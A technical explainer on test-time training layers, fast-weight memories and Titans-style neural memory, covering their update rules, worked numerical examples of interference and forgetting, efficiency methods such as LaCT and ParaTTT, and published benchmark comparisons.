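# Test-time training layers and neural memory that update during inference

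## What does it mean for a model to rewrite parameters while it runs?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers build one by training, a long process that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its predictions are good. In most systems those numbers then stay the same in every conversation the model handles.

Some architectures instead change part of their own parameters while they process an input, and the changed parameters serve as a memory of that input. Test-time training layers do this with a small model inside each layer. Titans, an architecture from Google Research, has a "neural memory", a module whose weights store associations from earlier text and return them in response to queries from later text. Other methods keep training some of the model's ordinary weights on the input as the model reads it. A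 memory layer, which is a large table of trained keys and values from which each token reads only a few rows, could also qualify if something rewrites those rows during use.

### Parameters, activations and the KV cache

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context is the sequence of tokens the model can draw on at a given moment, including the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own output so far.

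In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention layers connect tokens with one another. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a key (an address to write at), a value (the content to write), and a query (an address to read from). The layer keeps the keys and values of the tokens so far in a growing list, the KV cache. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with every stored key, converts the match scores into shares that sum to one, and returns the average of the stored values, weighted by those shares. The list keeps every entry separate, so recall is nearly lossless, but the list and the work per token both grow with the context. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, note that practical systems therefore set a maximum length, the context window, and discard whatever falls outside it.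 The model's parameters play no part in this storage and stay the same however long the context is.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes every sequence-modeling layer by its initial state, its rule for updating the state and its rule for producing output. In attention, the state is a list that starts empty, and each update appends one key and one value. In an older recurrent network, the state is a fixed-size vector, and each update mixes in one token. In a test-time training layer, the state is a set of weights, and each update is a small training step.

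### One gradient step

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w = 2, and turns an input x into the output w·x. For the input 1, it outputs 2, but the correct output is 5. A loss function measures this error, and with squared error the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 2·(2 − 5)·1 = −6, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new w is 2 − 0.1·(−6) = 2.6, and the loss on the same example drops to 5.76. More steps would bring the output closer to 5.

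The new value, 2.6, depends on the pair (1, 5), though nobody could work out the pair from 2.6 alone. The update also affects other inputs. The input 2 used to give 4 and now gives 5.2, although the correction was for the input 1. A network with many parameters can more easily keep such side effects small, but inputs still share the parameters.

### Fast weights, slow weights and two loops

Ordinary training consists of many of these steps and ends before anyone uses the model. A model with a rewritable memory keeps taking steps during inference, when it runs on users' inputs. The weights that change in response to those inputs are its fast weights. Its slow weights are set during training and stay fixed during inference. Fast weights are usually a modest share of a model's parameters. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 0.1 to 5 per cent in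 earlier designs and about 40 per cent in its own.

The fast weights are the parameters of a small function called the inner model, which can be a single matrix or a small neural network. Training the inner model on the input is called the inner loop. The outer loop is the ordinary training that sets everything else, including how the inner loop updates the fast weights and often their starting values.

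*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two loops using a transformer with all its attention layers removed. Only the MLP blocks remain, which are feed-forward networks that process each token by itself. This model predicts the third token from the second and has no access to the first. With test-time training, it first predicts the second token from the first, measures its error and takes a gradient step. It then predicts the third token with the updated weights, which carry information about the first token.

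How much this helped depended heavily on the outer loop. When Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights in the usual way, without accounting for later updates, the updates barely improved the toy model. When they trained the starting weights to give a low loss after the updates, the model performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens. In the larger designs too, a model can store things in its weights much better if training has prepared it to do so.

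Whether fast weights count as parameters depends partly on which loop is being considered. They are parameters in the inner loop, because gradient descent adjusts them. For the outer loop, Sun and colleagues write, the inner model's weight matrix is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", closer in role to a KV cache than to the rest of the network.

The starting values of the fast weights, written W0, are the same for every sequence. A reset returns the fast weights to W0, usually at the end of a sequence or session. An episode is one run of a model on a task or conversation. If a system resets between episodes, nothing in the fast weights carries over to the next one unless an operator restores it, either by saving a copy of the weights (a snapshot) and loading it later, or by logging the inputs and running them through the model again (a replay). *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test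 Time Training in Vision Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, resets the weights before each new test sample to keep information from leaking between samples.

### Notes and weight updates

Deployed systems already carry information from one episode to another, mostly as notes, which are text that a person or program saves outside the model and later places in its context. A forum essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, lists the common forms. Chat products summarise past conversations into a user profile. Coding agents load an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Retrieval systems search a store of documents and insert the relevant passages into the prompt. The essay compares this to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on a diary. The model's parameters stay frozen, and a note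 affects the model only as input, so removing the note from the context removes its effect. A person can also read, correct or delete the note.

The other familiar approach is to train the model further and keep the updated weights, so it doesn't have to reread any text afterwards. The update affects every input that passes through those weights, even unrelated ones, as with the input 2 in the one-parameter example. Based on an argument about mechanism, the essay suggests that further training might form new abstractions, whereas learning from context probably recombines representations the model already has.

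Fast weights fit neither description, because they resemble a weight update in some ways and context in others. Like a weight update, they contain no sentences and work by changing the function that a layer computes. Like context, they hold the content of one sequence, start from the same W0 each time, commonly vanish at a reset, and in many designs take the place of a KV cache. The form of the memory also doesn't determine how long it lasts, since an operator can delete a text file after an hour and keep a snapshot of fast weights for a year.

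### Where the idea comes from

The idea of weights that change quickly is older than the transformer. Irie and Gershman trace it to critics of fixed weights in the early 1980s. In 1981, von der Malsburg proposed that a network's effective weights be the product of a slow and a fast component. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut added the components instead of multiplying them, and trained both by the same gradient descent at different speeds. Neither proposal let the network learn how to change its fast weights.

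*Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) describes a system of two feed-forward networks. A slow network reads the input and outputs weight changes for a fast network, and gradient descent trains the slow network to output useful changes. Later work calls this a fast weight programmer. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains how the slow network can produce these changes. If it has one output for every fast weight, its size grows with the number of fast weights. It can instead output two short vectors, one with an entry for each unit where a connection begins and one with an entry for each unit where a connection ends. The change to each connection is the product of its two entries. This operation, the outer product, is still a common way to write a key and a value into a weight matrix.

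One of the 1991 experiments modeled a driver who has to remember where he parked. The fast network had one input, representing the question "where is my car?", and three outputs, one for each parking slot. A detector for the right slot switched on for a single time step, and the question came after an unpredictable delay with random distracting signals. Within 6,000 time steps the system learned to answer reliably, storing the car's position in the strengths of three connections. Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich who conducted the experiments for the paper, ran this one without marking where one episode ended and the next began. A companion experiment also had no boundaries and never reset the activations, and Schmidhuber warned that leftovers from past episodes could disturb later ones. The tasks were tiny, so they show that the mechanism works but little about its capacity. Interest revived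 with *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), which connected these systems to a simplified form of attention.

Language modelling had a separate line of its own. In dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010, a trained model continues to train on the text that tests it. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, cut the test text into short segments, five words each in their word-level experiments. The model predicts a segment, takes a gradient step on its errors, and moves on with the adjusted weights, so it never trains on a word before predicting it. A simple version of their update rule is

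θ ← θ − η∇L(s) + λ(θ_g − θ)

where θ stands for the current weights, L(s) for the loss on the segment just read, η for the learning rate and θ_g for the weights as training left them. The last term pulls the weights a fraction λ of the way back towards θ_g at each step, so the effect of older segments fades exponentially. It is an early example of deliberate forgetting.

The gains were large for the time. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a strong recurrent model's perplexity fell from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2 and from 57.7 to 51.1 on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text. Krause and colleagues link the larger drop to WikiText-2 keeping its articles in order, which leaves more repetition to exploit. They also tried a sparse version with about 250,000 adjustable numbers alongside a frozen model of 46 million parameters, and it kept roughly two thirds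 of the improvement on a character-level test. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the method to transformers and described the adjusted weights as a kind of memory for recurring patterns.

The term "test-time training" became common through image recognition. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, wanted classifiers to handle noise, fog and other corruptions that were absent from their training data. Test images have no labels, so the network learns from each one by predicting whether it has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on one image, classifies it and discards the updated weights. An online version takes one step per image and carries the weights over to the next. On corrupted photographs the online version usually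 did better, and on some corruptions its accuracy was still rising near the end of 50,000 images. Keeping the weights helped because successive images had the same kind of corruption. The experiments measured classification accuracy, so they do not show whether the weights retained anything about a particular image.

### Three things called test-time training

Tandon and colleagues define the term as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. That is wide enough to cover at least three practices:

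- a layer inside the network, which trains a small inner model on the sequence as the tokens pass through;
- an update of ordinary weights on the input, which trains existing parts of the model on the text it is reading;
- task-specific fine-tuning before an answer, which trains the model or a small add-on for one problem and then has it respond.

The fine-tuning sense is the easiest to confuse with the others because its results are often also labelled TTT. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC, a set of grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. For each puzzle, they built a small training set by holding out one example at a time and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and used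 it to answer the puzzle. On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 5 to 29 per cent. Training a separate adapter for each puzzle solved seven more puzzles than training a single adapter for all of them. In a footnote, the researchers describe their use of the term as related to, but distinct from, the one in which a network's hidden state is a set of trainable weights.

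*Agentic-TTT* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes fast-weight designs as part of the model's "memory substrate" and instead studies how deployed models acquire and reuse capabilities, including the decision of whether an earlier adaptation is enough for a new task. To be reused, an adaptation has to last beyond the task that produced it, and a fast-weight memory with a reset does not.

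The distinction between a special layer and ordinary weights is less clear in some methods. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) turns a language model's existing MLP blocks into fast weights, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds such updates to released models not designed for them. In both cases, the same matrices store what the model learned in training and what it has just read.

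## How does a test-time training layer work?

A test-time training layer largely separates what the model learned in training from what it has just read. It replaces an attention layer and, like attention, takes in token vectors and outputs one new vector per token. Sun and colleagues presented the design at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### One token, step by step

Write x for the vector of the current token and W for the fast weights as the previous token left them.

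1. The layer multiplies x by three matrices of slow weights, θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, which gives a key k, a value v and a query q.
2. It runs the key through the inner model f and measures the squared distance between the output and the value: ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².
3. It takes one gradient step on this loss, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W), where η is the learning rate.
4. It runs the query through the updated inner model and outputs z = f(q; W).

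The layer writes to its memory by taking a gradient step that trains f to output the token's value vector when given its key vector. This needs no external label, because both vectors come from the token itself. The layer reads after it writes, so a token's output can already draw on that token's content. The loss does not use the next token, unlike in methods that update ordinary weights on next-token errors.

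Sun and colleagues developed the three projections from a simpler task, in which f had to reconstruct the whole token from a corrupted copy. The value can be a reduced version of the token, since not everything in it is worth storing. A separate query lets the layer look up something other than what it has just stored.

In a test on a 125-million-parameter network reading sequences of 2,048 tokens, a single step on this loss lowered it for the token just read, and the advantage of the updated weights over the starting weights W0 grew along the sequence. In the middle layers, the loss rose along the sequence because the token vectors became longer, but the advantage over W0 still grew. The fast weights therefore pick up something general about the sequence. The losses were averaged over all test sequences, so they don't show how well the layer could return any particular token.

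### Two tokens in one matrix

The simplest inner model is a matrix, f(x) = Wx. Let it be two by two, start it at W0 = 0, use a learning rate of 1/2, and leave out the normalisation that real layers apply. *Vision-TTT* (2026), which applies such layers to images, analyses the token-by-token rule under the same settings. The gradient of the loss is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, so one step gives

W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

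The term in brackets is the correction, the difference between the target value v and the value W currently returns for k. The outer product with k stores this correction under the key k. If k has length 1, the new matrix returns exactly v for k.

Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). The matrix is still zero, so the correction is the value itself, and W becomes [[3, 0], [1, 0]], written row by row. The query (1, 0) now returns (3, 1).

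Token B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 2). Before any write for B, the matrix already returns (1.8, 0.6) for B's key, because that key overlaps with A's: their dot product is 0.6. The correction is (0, 2) − (1.8, 0.6) = (−1.8, 1.4), and after the write

W = [[1.92, −1.44], [1.84, 1.12]]

B's key now returns the correct value, (0, 2), but A's key returns (1.92, 1.84) instead of (3, 1). Writing B shifted the answer for A by B's correction times the overlap between the keys, 0.6 · (−1.8, 1.4) = (−1.08, 0.84), an effect called interference. The answer for A would not have changed if B's key had been at a right angle to A's, at (0, 1), and B would have overwritten A if the keys had been identical.

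The matrix [[3, −2.25], [1, 1.75]] returns both values exactly, and repeated passes over A and B would approach it. But the layer takes only one step per token, so it returns the latest item's value most accurately. With more tokens, capacity also becomes a limit, because a matrix of width d can store arbitrary values exactly for at most d independent keys. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the term "memory collisions" for what happens when a fixed-size state has to hold too much.

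### What the outer loop learns

The damage to A depended on the two keys, and training can change how the layer makes keys. The outer loop learns the three projections, the starting weights W0 and the learning rate, along with the rest of the network. The learning rate varies from token to token:

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

Here θ_lr is a learned vector, and σ maps its product with the token to a value between 0 and 1. A token with a rate near 0 barely changes the memory. Halving B's rate in the example would make A's key return (2.46, 1.42), which is closer to the correct value, but B's key would then return (0.9, 1.3) instead of (0, 2). Sun and colleagues set η_base to 1 for a linear inner model and 0.1 for a neural network, in each case the largest value they tried that kept training stable.

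The outer loop trains all of this to predict the next token. Adjusting θ_K requires computing how the prediction error would change if θ_K changed slightly. Much of that effect passes through the fast weights: θ_K determines the key, the key enters the gradient step, the gradient step changes W, and W determines what a later query returns. The outer loop therefore takes a gradient of a gradient. Software can differentiate the inner gradient like any other formula. In the linear case, it is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, which contains only sums and products.

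Suppose a later token queries A's address, gets (1.92, 1.84), and the model predicts the wrong word as a result. The outer gradient runs back through the read and B's write, and can push θ_K towards keys that overlap less or θ_lr towards a smaller step for tokens like B. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same route from the prediction error through the read and the earlier writes to the slow weights.

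The two loops minimise different losses. The inner loop learns only to bind keys to values, and whether that helps predict text depends on how the outer loop has arranged the keys, values and queries. In the usual form of learning to learn, each example for the outer loop is an entire dataset, and large collections of datasets are hard to find. Here each example is a sequence, as in normal training, so the method can use the same text corpora as any other language model. It needs more memory, though, because the backward pass uses the fast weights from many points in the sequence. Storing all of them would take too much space, so Sun and colleagues store some and recompute the others.

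### TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP

Sun and colleagues built two versions. TTT-Linear uses a square matrix as its inner model. TTT-MLP uses a network with two layers, a hidden layer four times as wide as the input, and a nonlinear function between them. Both versions have the same wrapper,

f(x) = x + LN(g(x))

where g is the matrix or the network and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The memory therefore outputs an addition to its input. As in attention, each layer splits into several heads that work independently, each with its own inner model. The 1.3-billion-parameter models have 24 layers with 32 heads of width 64. That works out at about 3 million fast weights for TTT-Linear and about 25 million for TTT-MLP.

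TTT-MLP differs from a matrix in more than size. As *PRISM* (2026) points out, every gradient step on a matrix is some correction times the key, so further steps on the same token still write at the same address. In TTT-MLP, the hidden layer first turns the key into a set of features, and training on the sequence changes that transformation too. In the example, A's and B's keys overlap by 0.6. A matrix can't reduce that overlap, but a network could map the keys to features that overlap less. However, a later write can also change how the network transforms an older key, so, judging from the mechanism alone, an item can suffer interference in more ways than in a matrix.

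### Mini-batches and the dual form

Each gradient in the rule above depends on the weights after the previous token's update, so the layer must process tokens one at a time. The chips that run language models are fast only when they do many operations at once. Sun and colleagues therefore group the tokens into mini-batches of 16. The layer computes all 16 gradients in parallel from the weights at the start of the mini-batch, then adds them up in order. The output for each token is still computed with a W that includes the updates from that token and all earlier ones.

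The drawback is that each gradient in a mini-batch is computed without the updates from the others. If A and B share a mini-batch, the layer computes B's correction from W0 = 0, and the matrix ends up as [[3, 0], [2.2, 1.6]]. A's key then returns (3, 2.2) and B's returns (1.8, 2.6), both of which are wrong. In the experiments, smaller mini-batches gave better perplexity, and a size of 16 was a compromise with speed. At the other extreme, a mini-batch that covers the whole sequence turns a layer with a linear inner model into linear attention, and *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) extends the comparison to a much wider class of these layers.

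Grouping the tokens still leaves 16 separate outer products, each as large as W. The dual form avoids computing them individually. Let K, V and Q hold the keys, values and queries of a mini-batch as columns. With a linear inner model and a constant learning rate, the final weights and all the outputs are

W_end = W_start − 2η(W_start K − V)Kᵀ

Z = W_start Q − 2η(W_start K − V) · mask(KᵀQ)

The product KᵀQ contains the dot product of every key with every query, and the mask sets an entry to zero if the key comes from a later token than the query. The layer can now multiply whole matrices, which the hardware does efficiently. The dual form gives the same outputs as the direct method. It does somewhat more arithmetic, but training with it ran more than five times faster. A version of it also works when the inner model is a neural network. Text generation produces one token at a time, so the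 layer uses the direct method for that.

### The 2024 experiments

Sun and colleagues built TTT-Linear up from linear attention, one change at a time, and measured the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model after each:

| Version, each row adding to the one above | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.91 |
| Improved linear attention | 15.23 |
| The same model, written as a TTT layer | 15.23 |
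| Learned W0 | 15.27 |
| Layer normalisation and residual connection in f | 14.05 |
| Mini-batches of 16 instead of 2,048 tokens | 12.35 |
| Learned learning rate | 11.99 |
| Mamba backbone | 11.09 |

The smaller mini-batches brought the largest gain, which fits the two-token example, where a write works better when it accounts for earlier writes. Learning W0 made perplexity slightly worse, but the later versions would not train stably without it. The last row changes the surrounding network to mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the layer, which has little to do with the memory. The gain attributed to each change might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

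The main experiments compared TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP with a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture from 2023 with a fixed-size state, at four sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally for the computation they used. With 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions did better than Mamba. On books with 32,000 tokens of context, perplexity kept falling towards the end of the sequence for the transformer and both TTT versions, but stopped falling for Mamba after about 16,000 tokens. At equal computation, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, which may be because a larger memory only helps when the context has enough information to fill it.

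These results are now dated. The largest models trained on only 26 billion tokens, and stronger recurrent layers have since replaced Mamba as the standard of comparison. Perplexity is also a poor proxy for memory because a model can lower its average loss without getting better at retrieval, as Cai and colleagues note.

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that speed was the weak point. On Google's TPU chips at 2,000 tokens, a training step took 0.27 seconds for TTT-Linear and 0.30 for the transformer. TTT-MLP spent much of its time moving weights in and out of memory, and its running time grew far more than expected from its operation count. The updated paper left open whether any neural-network version would overcome this slowdown or offer benefits that outweigh it.

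Video generation is one use where TTT layers seemed to help. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) added TTT-MLP layers to an existing video model with 5 billion parameters that could produce only three-second clips. A learned gate kept the new layers' contribution small at first so they wouldn't ruin the existing model. Attention covered each three-second segment, and the TTT layers ran across the whole sequence of over 300,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons, the model made one-minute videos that human raters preferred, by 34 Elo points, to those from models with other recurrent layers or local attention. The videos still had visible artifacts, and training took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 H100 chips.

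### Updating once per chunk

Zhang and colleagues attributed the slowness to small mini-batches. In a plain implementation, a chip that updates the fast weights every 16 tokens performs at most 16 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, but an H100 needs about 290 to use its full computing capacity. Earlier layers often used less than 5 per cent of a chip's capacity. Their design, Large Chunk Test-Time Training (LaCT), updates the weights once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens and uses up to 70 per cent of an A100's capacity. This made the large share of fast weights mentioned earlier practical, and the design needs only a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

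For text, the layer reads from the fast weights for every token in a chunk before it updates them with that chunk. If token A and a later token B are in the same chunk, B's query can't retrieve A from the fast weights. LaCT therefore adds sliding-window attention, which is normal attention limited to the most recent tokens. Recent text stays in a KV cache, and only older text depends on the fast weights.

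LaCT also changes the inner loss to −f(k)·v, which rewards output that points in the direction of the value. With a linear inner model, the gradient of this loss doesn't depend on the memory's current output, so the write adds the value without first subtracting that output. LaCT rescales the weights to a fixed size after every update, which keeps them from growing without limit. The best version also passes each update through Muon, an optimiser that evens out the update's strength across directions.

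Large chunks also had a drawback on text. Zhang and colleagues compared LaCT with gated linear attention, a recurrent layer that updates its state one token at a time, and gave both the same sliding window. LaCT did worse when it had a linear inner model and a state of equal size. With a nonlinear inner model, a state six times as large, and Muon, it beat both gated linear attention and a related layer, DeltaNet, on late-position loss and retrieval, at 760 million and 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not test reasoning, which earlier work had found to be a weakness of models with a fixed-size state.

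A later design, described in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, still computes all gradients from the weights at the start of a chunk, but combines them so that each token keeps its own learning rate, momentum and decay. In another later design, Cai and colleagues let all layers share a single memory, so an early layer can read what a deep layer wrote in the previous chunk. With the same total number of fast weights, sharing the memory raised a 760-million-parameter model's average retrieval accuracy from 25.8 to 27.9 per cent.

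### Training deep memories in parallel

Mini-batches and chunks both speed up computation by using out-of-date gradients. For a linear inner model, some methods can compute the exact token-by-token result in parallel. These methods fail for a neural network because its gradient depends nonlinearly on the current weights. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) get around this by guessing.

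ParaTTT splits each fast-weight matrix into two parts, W = W0 + ΔW. Training sets W0, and ΔW starts from zero in every sequence. For each token, the layer first shrinks ΔW by a learned factor and then adds a gradient step, so forgetting moves the weights back towards W0. ΔW holds everything the memory has taken from the current sequence, so a snapshot needs only ΔW, and setting ΔW to zero resets the memory completely.

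To process a prompt, ParaTTT starts by guessing that the hidden-layer gradients are zero for every token. Given a guess, the weight change ΔW at each position is a running sum, which existing parallel methods can compute. The layer then computes the gradients those weights would give, moves the guess most of the way towards them, and repeats. If the guess is right, another round leaves it unchanged. An exact result could take as many rounds as there are tokens, but the standard model uses two.

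In a test on one randomly initialised memory with 4,096 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as TTT-MLP's method with mini-batches of about five, and took 1/32 of the time. A complete 340-million-parameter model trained 4.9 times faster than one with TTT-MLP, but its throughput was still only about a third of that of models with linear memories.

Loo and colleagues trained the competing designs on the same 15.7 billion tokens, which allows a new comparison of TTT-MLP with Gated DeltaNet, a more recent layer with a linear memory. The SWDE benchmark measures how well a model extracts facts from web pages in its context.

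| 340M-parameter model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | SWDE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-MLP | 26.12 | 40.35 | 33.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.57 | 29.66 | 32.5 |
| ParaTTT | 25.46 | 26.93 | 41.9 |
| Transformer | 25.34 | 39.25 | 54.6 |

The original TTT-MLP gained little here from its extra computation. ParaTTT scored higher than the other two fixed-size memories, but the transformer, which keeps every key and value, was still well ahead on SWDE. The pattern was the same at 1.3 billion parameters, where ParaTTT scored 62.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 59.0 and the transformer 75.3. Each ParaTTT setting was trained only once, and the models were not matched for computation or memory size, so small differences mean little.

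ParaTTT reads a prompt with the faster, approximate method but generates text with exact steps, one token at a time. The same text can therefore leave somewhat different fast weights depending on whether the model read it or generated it. On sequences of 512 tokens, a few rounds brought the two methods' results close together, but on longer documents the gap was larger and extra rounds closed only part of it. To rebuild a session's memory by replay, an operator would probably need to log which parts the model generated, as well as the text, and process those parts token by token.

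## How does Titans-style neural memory work?

TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP have no separate mechanism for forgetting, so old content stays in the fast weights until later writes disturb it. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a gate that fades old content and a momentum term that spreads each write over several tokens. It also proposes three ways of combining this kind of memory with attention. It describes attention as a precise short-term memory with a limited window and the neural memory as a long-term one, where "long-term" means longer than the attention window but within a single sequence.

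### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

The memory M is a small feed-forward network with one or more layers. For a token x_t with the key k_t and the value v_t, it uses the same loss as a test-time training layer:

ℓ(M; x_t) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

Each token then changes the memory in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The symbols differ from those in the previous section:

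- M_{t−1} and M_t are the fast weights before and after token t.
- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, which Behrouz and colleagues call momentary surprise.
- θ_t is the learning rate.
- S_t is the change that the memory receives at token t. The previous change, S_{t−1}, is the past surprise.
- η_t is the share of the previous change that carries over, as in gradient descent with momentum.
- α_t is the forgetting gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to remove.

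The model computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token, and it learns how to compute them in the outer loop. It reads from the memory the same way a test-time training layer reads from its state.

The word "surprise" comes from psychology. People remember an event better if it violates their expectations. Behrouz and colleagues define surprise in their text as the gradient "with respect to the input", but their update uses the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. A gradient with respect to the input would have the size of a token vector, so it couldn't be added to the weights. Surprise is large when the memory returns the wrong value for a key. This can happen with an ordinary word, so surprise is different from the language model's difficulty in predicting the next word.

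Titans uses momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the memory might then fail to store what follows an important event. For example, suppose a linear memory starts at zero, with α = 0, η = 1/2 and θ = 1/4, and token A has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). A's step stores half of its value, so A's key returns (1.5, 0.5). If the next tokens have keys orthogonal to A's, their gradients don't change what A's key returns, but momentum adds another quarter of A's value, then an eighth, and so on. A's key returns (2.25, 0.75) after one more token and approaches (3, 1).

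In a linear memory, then, momentum continues an earlier write at the earlier key, and it strengthens the next token's write only if the two keys overlap. Titans makes some overlap likely, because a convolution mixes each key with those of neighbouring tokens. η also depends on the current token and can fall near 0, which drops the unfinished writes, for instance when the topic changes.

The forgetting gate multiplies the existing memory by 1 − α at each token. If α is constant, and ignoring later writes, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of a write remains after n tokens. Half remains after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − α) tokens, which is about 693 tokens for α = 0.001 and about 69 for α = 0.01. To keep half of a write for 16,000 tokens, α would have to be about 0.00004, and for two million tokens about 0.00000035.

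In practice α varies, so a memory can keep its content through a long stretch of text and then lose it quickly. One token with α = 0.5 erases the same fraction of the memory as 693 tokens with α = 0.001. The calculation is exact only for a linear memory. In a two-layer network, the gate shrinks both weight matrices, so the output can fall faster than the weights.

The forgetting gate in Titans shrinks all the fast weights, including the starting values W0, so forgetting moves the memory towards zero, whereas in ParaTTT it moves the memory back towards W0. Even α = 1 leaves a trace of the past because, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's All Connected*, Titans measures a token's surprise against the old memory before erasing it. In the two-token example of the previous section, suppose B arrives with α = 1 and no momentum. The memory then contains only B's correction,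 which assumed that A's entry would still be there, so B's key returns (−1.8, 1.4) instead of (0, 2).

The memory's state also includes the momentum, S. Resetting the module completely requires returning M to W0 and setting S to zero. A snapshot must include both M and S for the model to resume exactly where it stopped.

### Three ways to attach the memory

All three versions of Titans place a set of learned vectors at the start of the attention or memory input. Behrouz and colleagues call these vectors persistent memory, which is easy to confuse with the neural memory. The vectors are slow weights that hold knowledge about the task, while only the neural memory stores information from the input.

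In the first version, memory as a context (MAC), the model divides the sequence into segments and handles each one as follows:

1. The tokens of the new segment query the memory as the previous segment left it. This gives one retrieved vector for each token.
2. Attention processes the persistent vectors, the retrieved vectors and the segment itself as one sequence.
3. The memory updates its weights on the output of attention.
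4. The layer queries the updated memory with the same attention output, and the answer gates that output to give the final result.

The memory thus affects the output in two ways, as extra input to attention and as a gate at the end. Attention can ignore retrieved vectors that are irrelevant to the segment, and it also affects what the memory stores, because the memory is updated with attention's output rather than the raw tokens. That output can include content just retrieved from the memory, so reading old content may also write it back and slow its fading. This follows from the design, but the Titans experiments did not measure it.

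In the second version, memory as a gate (MAG), the memory and sliding-window attention process the layer's input in parallel. The memory uses that input directly for both writing and reading. The layer rescales both outputs and combines them through a nonlinear gate. Attention never receives the retrieved vectors as tokens, so it can't weight them, and the memory affects the layer's output only through the gate.

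The third version, memory as a layer (MAL), places the memory before sliding-window attention. The input is used to update the memory and to read from it, and attention then processes what was read. This design resembles most earlier hybrids of recurrent layers and attention. Its weakness is that attention has to work with the memory's output, although a residual connection also carries the original input around the block.

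Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without any attention, under the name LMM, for long-term memory module.

### What the experiments found

The Titans models had between 170 and 760 million parameters and trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The main results cover the three sizes from 340 million upwards. At 760 million, perplexity on WikiText was 25.21 for a transformer, 24.17 for a test-time training model and 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet. The neural memory alone reached 20.04, and MAG, the best version of Titans, reached 18.61.

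MAC scored higher than a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention on the average of eight language and reasoning tests, with 52.5 per cent against 51.4, but its perplexity was slightly worse, at 19.93 against 19.88. Behrouz and colleagues' claim that all three versions with attention outperformed earlier hybrids therefore doesn't hold for every measure.

The gap was much larger in retrieval. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to find one item hidden in a long text. Three versions of the test from the RULER benchmark, labelled PK, N and W, gave these accuracies at 16,000 tokens, four times the training length:

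| Model | PK (%) | N (%) | W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory alone | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, MAC | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Titans, MAG | 97.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Titans, MAL | 97.8 | 96.4 | 90.4 |

The memory alone did far better than the other recurrent layers, so attention doesn't explain the whole result. Behrouz and colleagues credit the combination of forgetting, momentum and a deep memory. However, the comparison includes neither an ordinary transformer nor Gated DeltaNet, which also has a forgetting gate and was the closest recurrent competitor on perplexity.

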